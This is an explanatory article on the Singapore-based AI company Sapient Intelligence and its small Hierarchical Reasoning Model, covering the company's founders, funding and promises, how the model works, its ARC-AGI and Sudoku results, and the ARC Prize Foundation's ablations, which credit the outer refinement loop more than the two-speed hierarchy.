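# Sapient Intelligence and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

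## What is Sapient Intelligence, and what has it promised?

Sapient Intelligence is an artificial intelligence company headquartered in Singapore, with roots at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In June 2025 it published its best-known work, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a small neural network for solving puzzles. HRM has about 27 million parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can have hundreds of billions. Yet Sapient reported that HRM scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract reasoning puzzles, ahead of much larger models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

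The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that runs the benchmark, tested HRM and confirmed that it worked, but there is disagreement about why. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), by Guan Wang and eight co-authors, credits a brain-inspired hierarchy in which a slow part of the network directs a fast part. The foundation's staff found that the hierarchy contributed little. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025), which presents a rival design, tentatively attributes most of the gain to recurrence rather than the hierarchy, meaning that the network runs repeatedly on its own earlier results. This matters to Sapient because the company presents its architecture as a new route to human-level AI.

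### The founders

Most of what is public about the founders' early years comes from Roytburg's *Two Gen Zers turned down millions from Elon Musk* (2025), a Fortune magazine profile that quotes only William Chen. Chen, who grew up partly in San Diego and Shenzhen, met Guan Wang when both were high-school students in Michigan, Chen as a boarder at Cranbrook Schools and Wang at a different school. On the day they met, they discussed what Chen calls their "metagoals". Chen wanted to optimise everything, and Wang wanted an "algorithm that solves any problem". Wang's goal is close to what the field now calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that matches or surpasses people at any cognitive task. Chen had offers from Carnegie Mellon and Georgia Tech but followed Wang to Tsinghua, where both struggled and failed some classes.

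OpenChat, a language model, came out in 2023. In Roytburg's telling, the two students trained it on a tiny, carefully chosen set of high-quality conversations instead of a mass of internet text. The technical paper, *OpenChat* (2023), describes a less dramatic achievement. The team started from Llama 2, a 13-billion-parameter model that Meta had already trained on a vast body of text, and tuned it further on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. Those conversations varied in quality, and the team's contribution was a method for learning from such mixed data with a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model adjusts its behaviour in response to rewards. The model beat earlier open models of its size, as well as OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, on three tests of instruction following. This is decent evidence that clever tuning can greatly improve a modest model,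 but not that anyone can skip the huge initial training run, because Meta had already done that.

OpenChat also led to the job offer in Roytburg's headline. Chen says Elon Musk wrote to the pair through xAI, then a new company, which wanted to hire them on a multimillion-dollar package. He says they refused because they had decided that large language models had built-in limits and wanted to design an architecture without those limits. Roytburg quotes no one from xAI, so this account relies on Chen alone.

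Who founded Sapient is slightly less clear than the profile suggests. VentureBeat interviewed a third cofounder, Austin Zheng, for its December 2024 report on the company's first big funding round. Later accounts leave Zheng out. The newsletter article *What is Sapient Intelligence & Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) ?* says Wang and Chen founded the company in 2024, Roytburg mentions only those two, and the mid-2026 version of Sapient's team page lists Wang as founder and chief executive and Chen as co-founder and head of strategy and management. None explains what became of Zheng. Most likely, Wang and Chen started the company and Zheng was an early partner who held the title of cofounder for a time. The division of labour between Wang and Chen is clearer. Wang studied computer science, and the website credits Wang with OpenChat; Chen studied mechanical engineering and worked at the drone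 maker DJI before turning to the business side.

### Money and offices

The round that VentureBeat reported was a $22 million seed round at a $200 million valuation. The investors included the venture capital firms Vertex Ventures and JAFCO and the Japanese trading house Sumitomo Corporation. About ten days later, Minerva Capital (2024), a firm that had helped with the fundraising, announced that Sapient had completed three rounds in six months and that its valuation had risen tenfold over that period, which implies a starting valuation of roughly $20 million. Minerva was advertising its own services and gave no numbers for the earlier rounds, so the tenfold figure deserves some caution. Sapient dates its origin to August 2024, which makes the company about four months old when the round became public. The HRM paper was still half a year away, so investors were paying for the founders and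 an idea.

Since then the company's timeline has shown a "Seed+" step in January 2025 and no further funding. In November 2025 Roytburg reported that Sapient was preparing to raise more money, open an American office within a month and perhaps change its name. However, Sapient Intelligence (2025) had already claimed a research centre in San Francisco in a July press release. By May 2026, when Sapient Intelligence (2026) announced a language model called HRM-Text, the company had over 40 people and offices in Singapore, Beijing and Palo Alto, and had not changed its name.

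### The case against bigger transformers

Nearly every large language model is a transformer. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, the model can combine a token with information from the tokens before it. The last layer's output is used to compute a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the stack again. Because the number of layers is fixed, the model can do only a limited amount of computation per token, and a hard problem may need more. The usual remedy is chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers and uses each step to work out the next.

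Sapient's founders think this is the wrong remedy. Zheng argued in 2024 that training a model to predict the next token makes it broad and fluent but leaves it weak on long, multi-step tasks, where it starts to hallucinate (confidently state things that are false). Wang and colleagues wrote in the HRM paper that chain of thought "is a crutch, not a satisfactory solution", because one wrong or misplaced step can derail everything after it. VentureBeat quoted the passage in *New AI architecture delivers 100x faster reasoning than LLMs*. On making models larger, Chen told Roytburg, "You can stack more layers," but "you're still hitting the limits of a probability model." The founders want a network that goes over a problem many times internally, in its own numerical representation rather than in words, so that extra thinking takes more computing time but no extra parameters. Sapient's design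 still uses transformer components inside this loop, so it differs less from transformers than it may sound.

Wang's second argument is biological. In the 2026 release, Wang said the brain runs on 20 watts and learns from about a billion tokens, so an intelligent system should not need trillions. This is less persuasive than it looks, because Wang also says that evolution refined the brain over millions of years. If so, unlike a freshly initialised network, a child does not start from nothing, and the billion tokens are only part of what shaped the brain.

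The case against scale has not fared very well on its strongest claim. In its review of 2025, ARC Prize (2025) ranked the invention and scaling-up of chain-of-thought reasoning alongside that of the transformer, and described clear progress by the systems that use it on the kind of puzzle Sapient had chosen to test its approach. If there is a structural ceiling, those systems had not yet reached it. But ARC Prize also observed that today's systems reason well only in areas where the underlying model has plenty of knowledge, and called this strange. It listed the separation of knowledge from reasoning among the ideas still missing, and Sapient would say it is working on roughly that.

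### The promises, one by one

Zheng made the first set of promises in December 2024. He told VentureBeat that the company's model solved Sudoku with 95% accuracy and was the best neural network on the market at it. Sapient had given the model unfinished boards, the rules and the final solutions, and left it to work out the steps by trial and error. An ordinary computer program can solve any Sudoku in an instant, but it is notable for a neural network to learn how from examples. Outsiders could not check the 95% figure, because Sudoku puzzles vary enormously in difficulty and Zheng did not say which ones the model was tested on. Sapient largely made good on the claim in July 2025, when it released HRM's code and reported near-perfect accuracy on a named set of very hard puzzles, a result anyone can try to reproduce.

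Sapient's other major promise in 2024 was an autonomous coding agent. It planned to put one inside its investors' companies, where the agent would learn the code base and then maintain and extend it, with supervisors checking the work only before it went live. Sapient planned to follow this with general personal assistants, and to make robots a main focus for the following year or two. There is no public sign of the coding agent. Neither the July 2025 release nor the May 2026 release mentions it, and the 2026 list of target fields covers robotics, quantitative finance, healthcare, scientific research and climate prediction. Meanwhile, other companies have made coding agents an everyday product.

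In July 2025 Sapient's claims moved towards science and medicine. According to the company's release, HRM "raises subseasonal-to-seasonal (S2S) forecasting accuracy to 97 %". These forecasts cover the period from about two weeks to a few months ahead, when weather is very hard to predict, so a real jump in accuracy would be important. But the release gives no study, region, measure of accuracy or earlier figure for comparison. High accuracy does not always require skill, since a daily forecast of no snow in Singapore would be right more than 97% of the time. The figure is therefore almost uninformative until Sapient publishes the test. The same release mentions partnerships with "leading medical research institutions" on diagnosing rare diseases but does not name the institutions.

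That November Chen told Roytburg that Sapient's models already matched the state of the art in forecasting for weather, quantitative trading and medical monitoring, and that they hallucinated far less than ordinary language models. Wang had made a similar claim about hallucinations in July. Neither gave figures. The hallucination claim is also hard to interpret because HRM, as published in 2025, fills in grids and does not write prose. Its errors therefore cannot include invented court cases or made-up quotations, and comparing it with a chatbot means little unless both systems do the same task.

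Chen expects AGI within a decade, and the founders are confident that their own model will get there first. No evidence available now could settle this forecast. Chen's reason for trying is that "it's like Pandora's box, if we're not going to make it, someone else will." People at several AI companies have reasoned this way. The argument depends on AGI coming regardless and on it being better for Sapient to build it than for someone else to. Chen asserts only the first. The second needs some reason to think that Sapient would handle AGI more safely than its rivals, and Chen's published remarks do not include one. The company's website also lists "Open AGI" among its core values, with the gloss "Everyone builds", and it is not obvious that someone who takes the Pandora comparison seriously should want everyone to build AGI.

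Outsiders can check only the promises about puzzles, and they have done so mostly on ARC-AGI.

### ARC-AGI

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the benchmark in 2019. ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, and its tasks are meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. Each task is a small puzzle on coloured grids. The solver sees a few demonstration pairs, each with an input grid and an output grid, and has to infer the rule that turns one into the other. It must then produce the output for a new input.

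In a made-up example, the input of the first demonstration pair has three blue squares near the top of a black grid. In the output, the same squares are on the bottom row, each directly below where it started. In the second pair, five red squares also drop to the bottom. The test input has two green squares and one yellow. Most people see at once that the squares fall straight down and that colour makes no difference. A computer usually receives the grids as rows of integers, with one number for each colour, and isn't told that squares can fall. The next task will have a quite different rule.

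ARC-AGI has three versions. ARC-AGI-1 is the original, and ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format but is harder. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize scheduled for early 2026, replaces the fixed puzzles with hundreds of new games. A player has to explore each game to find out its goal, and the scoring compares how efficiently people and machines act.

For the first two versions, the meaning of a score also depends on which tasks it comes from. Anyone can download the training tasks and the Public Evaluation set, including the answers. The foundation keeps a Semi-Private set hidden to verify the scores of outside models, and holds back further private tasks for its yearly contest. It hides these tasks to stop developers from fitting a system to the answers, deliberately or not, but this no longer gives full protection. While testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, ARC Prize noticed that the model's written reasoning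 used the benchmark's colour code, in which 3 means green, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model had evidently been trained on a lot of ARC material. ARC Prize concluded that hidden tasks that closely resemble the public ones can reward familiarity with ARC, though it could not tell how much this had raised scores.

In its July 2025 release, Sapient reported that HRM scored 5% on ARC-AGI-2. In December 2025, the best verified score for a commercial model was 37.6%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at $2.20 per task. Poetiq had reached 54%, at about $30 per task, by wrapping Gemini 3 Pro in a program that made it check and revise its answers. The winner of the year's contest, which limits computing power, scored 24% at 20 cents per task. These comparison figures are a year old, and newer models have since replaced both Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

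Both that 5% and HRM's 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1 were higher than the scores of the models Sapient had picked for comparison, including DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high, which scored 34.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Sapient said at the time that it expected to publish stronger ARC-AGI scores soon. In May 2026 it was still citing the 2025 results in its press release, which named the OpenAI model HRM had beaten as "OpenAI o3", a different and larger model than o3-mini-high.

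## How does the Hierarchical Reasoning Model work, and what did its paper report?

Wang and colleagues designed HRM to get more depth, meaning more layers of computation in sequence, out of a small network. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* cites theoretical work on problems that a network of fixed depth, such as a transformer, cannot solve in a single pass because they require too many dependent steps. That work concerns what happens as problem size grows without limit, so it doesn't establish whether a transformer can learn 9×9 Sudoku. Wang and colleagues tested this by training transformers on 3.8 million puzzles. Widening an eight-layer transformer from 27 million to 872 million parameters brought no gain. Adding layers helped a lot, but accuracy levelled off well below 100%.

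Recurrence is another way to add depth, but "Hierarchical Reasoning Model" attributes two problems to ordinary recurrent networks. The internal state tends to settle after a few steps, and further steps then change almost nothing. Training also takes a lot of memory and computation, because the usual method, backpropagation through time, stores every intermediate state and works back through all of them.

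The authors looked to the brain for a way around both problems. Higher regions of the cortex integrate information over longer periods than lower regions do, and feedback loops let the slow regions guide the fast ones. The authors cite slow theta waves (4–8 cycles a second) and fast gamma waves (30–100) as signs of these different speeds, but note in a footnote that HRM's modules do not correspond to particular brain rhythms.

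### One pass through the network

HRM has four trainable parts: an input network, a fast "low-level" L-module, a slow "high-level" H-module and an output network. The input network turns each cell of a puzzle into a vector, here a list of 512 numbers. An ARC grid, padded to 30 by 30 cells, becomes 900 vectors. Each module keeps a state of the same shape, one vector per cell, as its working memory. If $\tilde{x}$ is the encoded puzzle, $z_L$ and $z_H$ are the two states, and $f_L$ and $f_H$ are the two modules, then step $i$ of the computation, which produces the states $z_L(i)$ and $z_H(i)$, is:

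$$z_L(i) = f_L\big(\tilde{x},\ z_L(i-1),\ z_H(i-1)\big)$$

$$z_H(i) = \begin{cases} f_H\big(z_L(i),\ z_H(i-1)\big) & \text{if } T \text{ divides } i \\ z_H(i-1) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The L-module updates its state at every step, using its own previous state, the H-module's state and the puzzle. After every $T$ L-module updates, the H-module uses the result to update its own state once. This completes one cycle, and $N$ cycles make a segment. At the end of the segment, the output network uses the H-module's state to compute a probability for each possible symbol in every cell, so HRM fills in the whole grid at once.

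Wang and colleagues set both $N$ and $T$ to 2, and *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), a later study of the network's inner workings, uses the same values. A segment therefore updates the modules in the order L, L, H, L, L, H. Jolicoeur-Martineau, who introduced a smaller rival to HRM in *Less is More* (2025), calculates that these six updates make 24 layers, because each module is a four-layer transformer.

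The two modules have the same design and size, but they run at different frequencies, and only the L-module receives the puzzle directly. The design doesn't force the H-module to plan or the L-module to handle details, so any such division of labour would come from training.

The authors call the effect they wanted "hierarchical convergence". While the H-module's state stays fixed, the L-module's state moves towards an equilibrium, a point where further updates would barely change it. When the H-module updates, the L-module starts moving towards a new equilibrium. As evidence, the authors plotted how much each state changed at every step. In an ordinary recurrent network, the changes soon shrank to almost nothing. In HRM, the L-module's changes shrank within each cycle and jumped again after each H-update, while the H-module settled gradually. However, Jolicoeur-Martineau points out that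 the plot shows seven cycles of seven L-updates, while the reported scores used two cycles of two. With only two updates per cycle, the L-module has much less time to settle.

### Training without retracing every step

To train a network, a program measures the error in the network's answer and uses backpropagation to work out how to adjust each parameter. Doing this for every step would use more memory, so HRM takes a shortcut called the one-step gradient. The first four updates of a segment run without being recorded for training, and backpropagation covers only the last L-update and the last H-update. It goes from the output back to the H-module's final state, then to the L-module's final state and the input network, where it stops.

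The justification is a fixed-point assumption. Suppose the H-module's state has reached a value $z_H^\star$ that another full cycle would leave unchanged. The implicit function theorem, a standard result in calculus, then gives the exact effect of the parameters $\theta$ on that value, however the network got there:

$$\frac{\partial z_H^\star}{\partial \theta} = (I - J)^{-1}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta}$$

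Here $F$ is one full cycle, which turns an old H-state into a new one. The matrix $J$ measures how strongly a small change in the old H-state alters the new one, and $I$ is the identity matrix. Inverting $I - J$ takes a lot of computation, but the inverse expands into the series $I + J + J^2 + \dots$, in which each further term traces effects one cycle further back. Wang and colleagues keep only $I$. This approximation is good if the state is near a fixed point and the discarded terms are small. Jolicoeur-Martineau doubts that so few updates can reach a fixed point, and later researchers have tested the assumption.

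One segment is often not enough for a hard puzzle, so HRM runs again from the two states it has just produced, in what is called the outer refinement loop. During training, the program compares the answer with the correct one after every segment, adjusts the parameters, and passes the states on "detached", meaning that the next segment treats them as fixed inputs and no correction flows back into the segment that produced them. The authors call this method deep supervision. It trains the network to improve a half-finished state, whatever the earlier segments did.

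With a maximum of 16 segments, HRM can compute 24 × 16 = 384 layers in sequence, which is a lot of depth for a small network. Its two modules contain only eight distinct layers between them, and no correction travels through more than eight layers at a time. The authors argue that HRM is Turing-complete, meaning that it could in principle carry out any computation given enough time and memory, but the 16-segment cap limits its time.

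### Deciding when to stop

Adaptive computation time (ACT) shortens training by letting the program move on from a puzzle before it has run 16 segments. After each segment, a small extra output layer turns the H-module's state into two scores between 0 and 1, one for halting and one for continuing. HRM learns these scores through Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. Halting earns 1 if every cell of the answer is correct at that point and 0 otherwise. Continuing earns nothing immediately, so its target is the higher of the two scores after the next segment. If the halt score is 0.3 and the continue score is 0.6, HRM runs another segment. The program also sometimes sets a random minimum number of segments to encourage longer computation.

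According to Jolicoeur-Martineau, training on hard Sudoku puzzles took fewer than two segments per puzzle on average. This saves less computation than the segment count suggests, because Sapient's code runs the network a second time to compute the target for continuing. At test time, HRM always runs all 16 segments. On Sudoku, a model trained with a limit of eight segments did better with 16. Extra segments made little difference on ARC-AGI, which Wang and colleagues attribute to ARC solutions needing only a few transformations.

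### How HRM takes the ARC test

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025) explains that HRM receives a single input grid and a puzzle embedding, a learned vector that identifies the task. The network needs this embedding to tell which rule to apply because it never receives the task's demonstration pairs together. A language model taking ARC-AGI, by contrast, reads the pairs in its prompt and then answers the test input.

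In the puzzle where coloured squares fall to the bottom of the grid, HRM trains on each demonstration input together with that task's embedding and learns to produce the matching output. At test time it receives the new input with the same embedding. By then the rule is stored in the embedding and the network's parameters, so HRM can attempt a task only after training on its demonstrations. Sapient's researchers told ARC Prize that they had also tried giving the network a task's other input-output pairs as context. They said this worked well on larger ARC-like datasets, but embeddings did much better on ARC itself, where data is scarce.

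Two or three demonstration pairs are very little to learn from, so Sapient adds altered copies of them. Sapient released its code on 21 July 2025, and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code, hosts a copy of the script that prepares the ARC data. The script rotates or reflects each task, shuffles the nine colours other than black, and keeps up to 1,000 distinct variants. It also shifts grids within the 30×30 frame. Each rotated or recoloured variant needs its own embedding because the rule may change. For example, after a quarter turn clockwise, the falling squares slide to the left. At test time, HRM solves 1,000 variants of the test input, and the program reverses the transformation on each answer. The two most common answers become the two attempts that ARC-AGI allows.

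The embeddings take up far more space than the network. For ARC-AGI-2, 1,120 tasks with 1,000 variants each, at 512 numbers per embedding, come to about 570 million numbers. The trained model for that benchmark, *HRM-checkpoint-ARC-2* on Hugging Face, is a 2.25-gigabyte file. That is roughly the space 570 million numbers would need at four bytes each, whereas 27 million parameters would need only about 0.1 gigabytes. The advertised 27 million therefore almost certainly excludes the embeddings. That figure is reasonable for the network, which uses one embedding at a time, but it understates how much HRM stores about the tasks.

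Training HRM on the evaluation tasks' demonstration pairs is within the rules, because any solver may use them. The first version of *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* described the training data so loosely that a reader could think it contained the test answers. The current version states that the data includes the evaluation tasks' demonstration pairs and test inputs but not the answers. The script keeps the answers out of the training set, and ARC Prize found no leak. HRM was still trained on every evaluation task's demonstrations, in up to 1,000 variants, before the test.

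For ARC-AGI-1, the "1,000 examples" in Sapient's publicity are 960 tasks, each with several pairs of grids: 400 tasks from the official training set, 400 from the Public Evaluation set and 160 from ConceptARC, a related collection of puzzles. Wang and colleagues write that they used only the official dataset, which is not quite right. Augmentation turns the 960 tasks into nearly a million variants. For Sudoku, the examples are 1,000 puzzles, which the program multiplies by swapping digits and rearranging blocks of rows. Only the maze model trained on 1,000 examples without augmentation. Even so, HRM learned from impressively little independent material, with no pretraining.

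### The reported scores

Wang and colleagues trained HRM from scratch for each benchmark and compared it with three language models that use chain of thought. They also trained a transformer of HRM's size, which they call "Direct pred". The scores are percentages of puzzles solved.

| Benchmark | HRM | o3-mini-high | Claude 3.7 | DeepSeek R1 | Direct pred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 40.3 | 34.5 | 21.2 | 15.8 | 21.0 |
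| ARC-AGI-2 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Sudoku-Extreme | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Maze-Hard | 74.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The ARC scores are less comparable than they appear in the table. HRM's come from the Public Evaluation set, while the language models' come from the official leaderboard, which uses the hidden Semi-Private set. The comparison also depends on which language models are included and how they are set up. Jolicoeur-Martineau lists ARC-AGI-1 scores of 28.6% for Claude 3.7 with a 16K setting, instead of the 8K setting Wang and colleagues used, and 66.7% for xAI's much larger Grok 4. HRM had also trained on these particular tasks, while the language models are general systems.

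Sudoku-Extreme and Maze-Hard are Sapient's own selections of difficult puzzles. On Sudoku-Extreme, tdoku, a conventional solving program, guesses and backtracks an average of 22 times per puzzle, compared with 0.45 times on Sudoku-Bench, another recent set. The mazes are 30 by 30 cells with a shortest route of more than 110 steps, and only a shortest route counts as correct. The language models' scores of zero don't show how close they came, because a single wrong digit or step fails the whole puzzle. A language model that could write and run its own solving program could solve these puzzles easily.

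Sapient's 55% Sudoku accuracy comes from training on 1,000 puzzles. The near-perfect accuracy it has also reported comes from Sudoku-Extreme-Full, which has 3,831,994 training puzzles. The paper's abstract and the July press release both mention "1,000 examples" and "near-perfect" together, and VentureBeat then reported that HRM had reached near-perfect accuracy on Sudoku and mazes from 1,000 examples each. That is wrong for Sudoku, and the only maze score in the paper is 74.5%. The 55% seems reliable, since a user who repeated the 1,000-puzzle training got 53%, according to Hugging Face's *HRM Sudoku-Extreme Checkpoints*.

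HRM also takes little compute to train. Wang told VentureBeat that training it on professional-level Sudoku took about two GPU hours (a GPU hour is one graphics processor running for one hour), and that training it for ARC-AGI took between 50 and 200.

### The authors' evidence for the hierarchy

To see how HRM works toward an answer, the authors decoded its states into grids after each step. In mazes, it seemed to explore several routes at once and then drop the bad ones. In Sudoku, it filled in digits, broke rules and revised its entries, which the authors compare to a search that backtracks from dead ends. On ARC tasks, it gradually improved the grid. These grids hint at how the network solves problems, but they show draft answers, not the reasons for each change. The authors leave open which algorithms the network has learned.

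They also compared HRM with the brains of mice. The comparison uses the participation ratio, which measures how many independent directions a network's activity varies in:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Each $\lambda_i$ is the amount of variation along one direction. The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and 10 if it spreads evenly over ten. In an HRM trained on the full Sudoku set, the H-module had a ratio of 89.95, which is 2.98 times the L-module's 30.22. Higher regions of the mouse cortex also have higher ratios than lower ones, by a factor of about 2.25. In an untrained HRM, the two modules had similar ratios (40.75 and 42.09), so the difference arises in training.

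Wang and colleagues call this a close match and suggest that HRM has learned a fundamental principle of organisation. Two numbers are weak evidence for such a broad claim, especially when one is a third larger than the other. The pattern could also have a simpler cause. The output network reads its answer from the H-module's state, so that state has to differ for every puzzle with a different solution, and this alone could spread its activity over more directions. Wang and colleagues themselves stress that the evidence is correlational and does not show that HRM needs this pattern to solve puzzles.

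Their more direct evidence is a comparison with other networks. On the full Sudoku set, HRM did better than both an ordinary transformer and a recurrent one at the same computational depth, which suggests that its design helps beyond plain repetition, at least on Sudoku. On ARC-AGI-1 the only comparison is with Direct pred, an eight-layer transformer trained on the same data. Direct pred scored 21.0%, about the same as a network that Liao and Gu had designed specially for ARC, while HRM scored nearly twice that, at 40.3%. The authors credit the improvement to the hierarchical framework and ACT together. But ACT makes sense only in a model that runs for several segments, and they do not make clear whether Direct pred had an outer refinement loop of its own. If it did not, the loop could account for much of the gain, and the paper has no ablation on ARC that would separate the loop's effect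 from the hierarchy's.

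## What did the ARC Prize team find was behind the score?

The ARC Prize Foundation published its analysis of HRM on 15 August 2025. By then, discussions of the model on X had drawn over 4 million views, by ARC Prize's count. The foundation went beyond its usual check of the score and ran ablations to learn which parts of HRM produced the result. Konstantin Schürholt, a researcher at Ndea, an AI lab that Chollet co-founded, led the work. The team made small changes to Sapient's code and released them so anyone can repeat the experiments.

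### The verified scores

On 100 Semi-Private tasks from ARC-AGI-1, HRM scored 32%. The run took 9 hours and 16 minutes and cost $148.50, or $1.48 per task. This is expensive for such a small network, but it included training as well as testing. On 120 hidden tasks from ARC-AGI-2, HRM scored 2%, which is two or three tasks, at a cost of $201. That run took 12 hours and 35 minutes. ARC Prize's limit is 12 hours, but it accepted the result because its own team had added about 50 minutes of optional checkpoints.

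ARC Prize gives Sapient's own ARC-AGI-1 score as 41%, but the current version of the HRM paper gives 40.3%. The team didn't think the nine-point drop between public and hidden tasks was a sign of overfitting, which would mean that Sapient had fitted HRM to the public tasks in ways that don't carry over to others. It called the drop "on the high side of normal variation", because nobody had matched the two sets for difficulty, and said that an overfitted model might have fallen to 10% or less.

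Earlier results support this reading. In 2024 ARC Prize tested five language models on both sets, and all five scored lower on the hidden one, by 3 to 7 points. Claude 3.5, for example, fell from 21% to 14%. HRM lost more points, but it started from a higher score, and its relative loss of about 22% was smaller than that of four of the five language models. Chance could also account for part of the drop, since a score of 32% on only 100 tasks has a standard error of almost five points.

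The ARC-AGI-2 result is harder to excuse, because HRM fell from 5% to 2% on sets that the foundation had matched for difficulty. But the difference is about four tasks. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) warn in *ARC-AGI-2* that scores below 5% on this benchmark are generally not meaningful, because a system can reach them through incidental patterns. ARC Prize did not count HRM's 2% as material progress.

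### HRM against language models on the same tasks

When Sapient claimed that HRM had beaten OpenAI's o3-mini-high, it compared HRM's score on the public tasks with o3-mini-high's score on the hidden ones. The verified result allows a fairer comparison. The other scores in this table come from Chollet and colleagues' list of results on the Semi-Private sets as of May 2025. The ARChitects system won the 2024 ARC Prize contest.

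| System | ARC-AGI-1 (%) | ARC-AGI-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ARChitects | 56.0 | 2.5 |
| o3 (medium) | 53.0 | 3.0 |
| o4-mini (medium) | 41.8 | 2.4 |
| o3-mini-high | 34.5 | 3.0 |
| HRM | 32 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 (8K) | 21.2 | 0.9 |

HRM scored slightly below o3-mini-high on the same tasks in both benchmarks, though 2.5 points on 100 tasks is too small a gap to show which system is better. It clearly beat Claude 3.7 on ARC-AGI-1. The larger o3, which Sapient's 2026 press release said HRM had beaten, solved over half of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks at its medium setting. Still, 32% is a remarkable score for a network with 27 million parameters and no pretraining, and ARC Prize called it impressive for a model of that size.

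### Replacing the hierarchy with a transformer

In the first ablation, the team replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer that had the same number of parameters. They kept everything else the same, including the outer refinement loop, the puzzle embeddings, the augmentation and the vote over answers. The transformer came within about 5 points of HRM. The two did equally well with a single segment. HRM pulled ahead with more segments, but the gap narrowed again as the number of segments rose further.

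The comparison, if anything, favored HRM, because the team did not tune the transformer's training settings, whereas Sapient had presumably chosen HRM's settings to suit HRM. HRM also does more computation with the same parameters, because it uses each module several times per segment, and ARC Prize suggests that this may explain part of the gap. The hierarchy itself could therefore contribute less than 5 points on ARC.

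The team also varied how many times the H-module and L-module update, and any change from Sapient's setting of two and two lowered the score. This gives Sapient's design some support, because it shows that the arrangement of the updates makes some difference. But that setting could be the best one for HRM even if the hierarchy is no better than a plain transformer.

This ablation counts against the two-speed hierarchy, but not against Sapient's broader idea that a small network can gain a lot by going over a problem many times. The replacement was a "regular transformer" internally, but it still ran repeatedly on its own earlier results, which a standard language model does not do within its layers.

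### The outer refinement loop

In the second set of experiments, the team trained versions of HRM with different maximum numbers of segments to measure how much the repetition affected the score. Going from one segment to two, which allows a single round of refinement, raised the score by 13 points. Going from one to eight doubled the score.

Wang and colleagues left it unclear whether Direct pred, their plain transformer baseline, had an outer loop of its own. If eight segments double HRM's score to about 41%, HRM with one segment must score roughly 20%, almost the same as Direct pred's 21.0%. A transformer inside the loop scores about 36%. The simplest explanation is that Direct pred had no loop, and that the loop accounts for around 15 of the 19 points that HRM gained over it.

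ACT, the learned stopping signal, cut the number of segments per task during training, as Sapient intended, but contributed little to accuracy. The score stayed within a few points of a version that always ran 16 segments. ARC Prize also points out that an earlier design, the Universal Transformer, already combined a refinement loop around a transformer with a form of ACT.

The team then tested whether the loop helps because HRM runs for longer at test time or because it learns better during training. They took a model trained with up to 16 segments and allowed it only one at test time. It scored more than 15 points higher than a model trained and tested with one segment. Allowing it more segments at test time added much less. On these figures, a fully trained HRM would score about 35% with a single segment at test time.

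On ARC, a single segment, which uses 24 of the 384 layers that HRM can run, earns most of the score, as long as the network was trained with the loop. This doesn't fit very well with Sapient's emphasis on depth. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* had already acknowledged that extra computation at test time brings little on ARC. ARC Prize also found that using the loop in training matters a great deal, but did not explain why.

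### How much HRM learns from other tasks

For the third ablation, the team removed 560 of HRM's 960 training tasks and trained only on the demonstration pairs of the 400 evaluation tasks. The score with two attempts per task (pass@2) fell from 41% to 31%. ARC Prize concluded that most of HRM's performance comes from training on the tasks in the test, and that HRM is fundamentally similar to a method by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu that uses no other tasks.

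*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) describes CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 parameters. It starts afresh on every puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes. It is based on the idea that the shortest complete description of a puzzle will usually contain the right answer. For the puzzle in which coloured squares fall to the bottom of the grid, stating the inputs and the rule takes less space than listing every cell of every output, and the rule also determines the missing output.

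Searching through all possible descriptions would take far too long, so CompressARC uses a neural network to approximate the search. The network turns random numbers $z$ into a full set of grids for the puzzle, including the missing one. Training adjusts the network, along with the mean $\mu$ and spread $\Sigma$ of the random numbers, to make this quantity as small as possible:

$$L = \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu,\Sigma)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big) + \text{cross-entropy}(\text{predicted grids},\ \text{known grids})$$

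The first term measures how much information the network needs from $z$, beyond pure noise, to produce this puzzle. The second measures how much more information it would need to correct its mistakes in the known grids. The formula omits the missing grid, so the network fills it in with whatever follows from the shortest description of the known grids.

CompressARC solves 20% of the public evaluation tasks (ARC Prize gives the figure as 21%). Like HRM, it finds a task's rule by adjusting a network's parameters on that task's own examples after receiving the task, which researchers call test-time training. The designs are otherwise quite different. Liao and Gu built the symmetries of ARC into their network, so that rotating or recolouring a puzzle changes the output in the same way, while HRM has to learn these symmetries from augmented copies. HRM also trains on hundreds of tasks together.

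Even when trained on only the 400 evaluation tasks, HRM could learn something from one task that helped it with another. The ARC Prize team didn't have time to run a stricter experiment, with a separate HRM trained for each task, but speculated that the result would closely match CompressARC's 21%.

If that guess is right, it undermines the team's conclusion that learning across tasks has "limited benefits". A fall from 41% to 21% would mean that about half of HRM's score depends on other tasks. Even the measured fall of 10 points is a quarter of the score and twice the gap between HRM and the transformer, which the team called minimal when assessing the hierarchy's effect.

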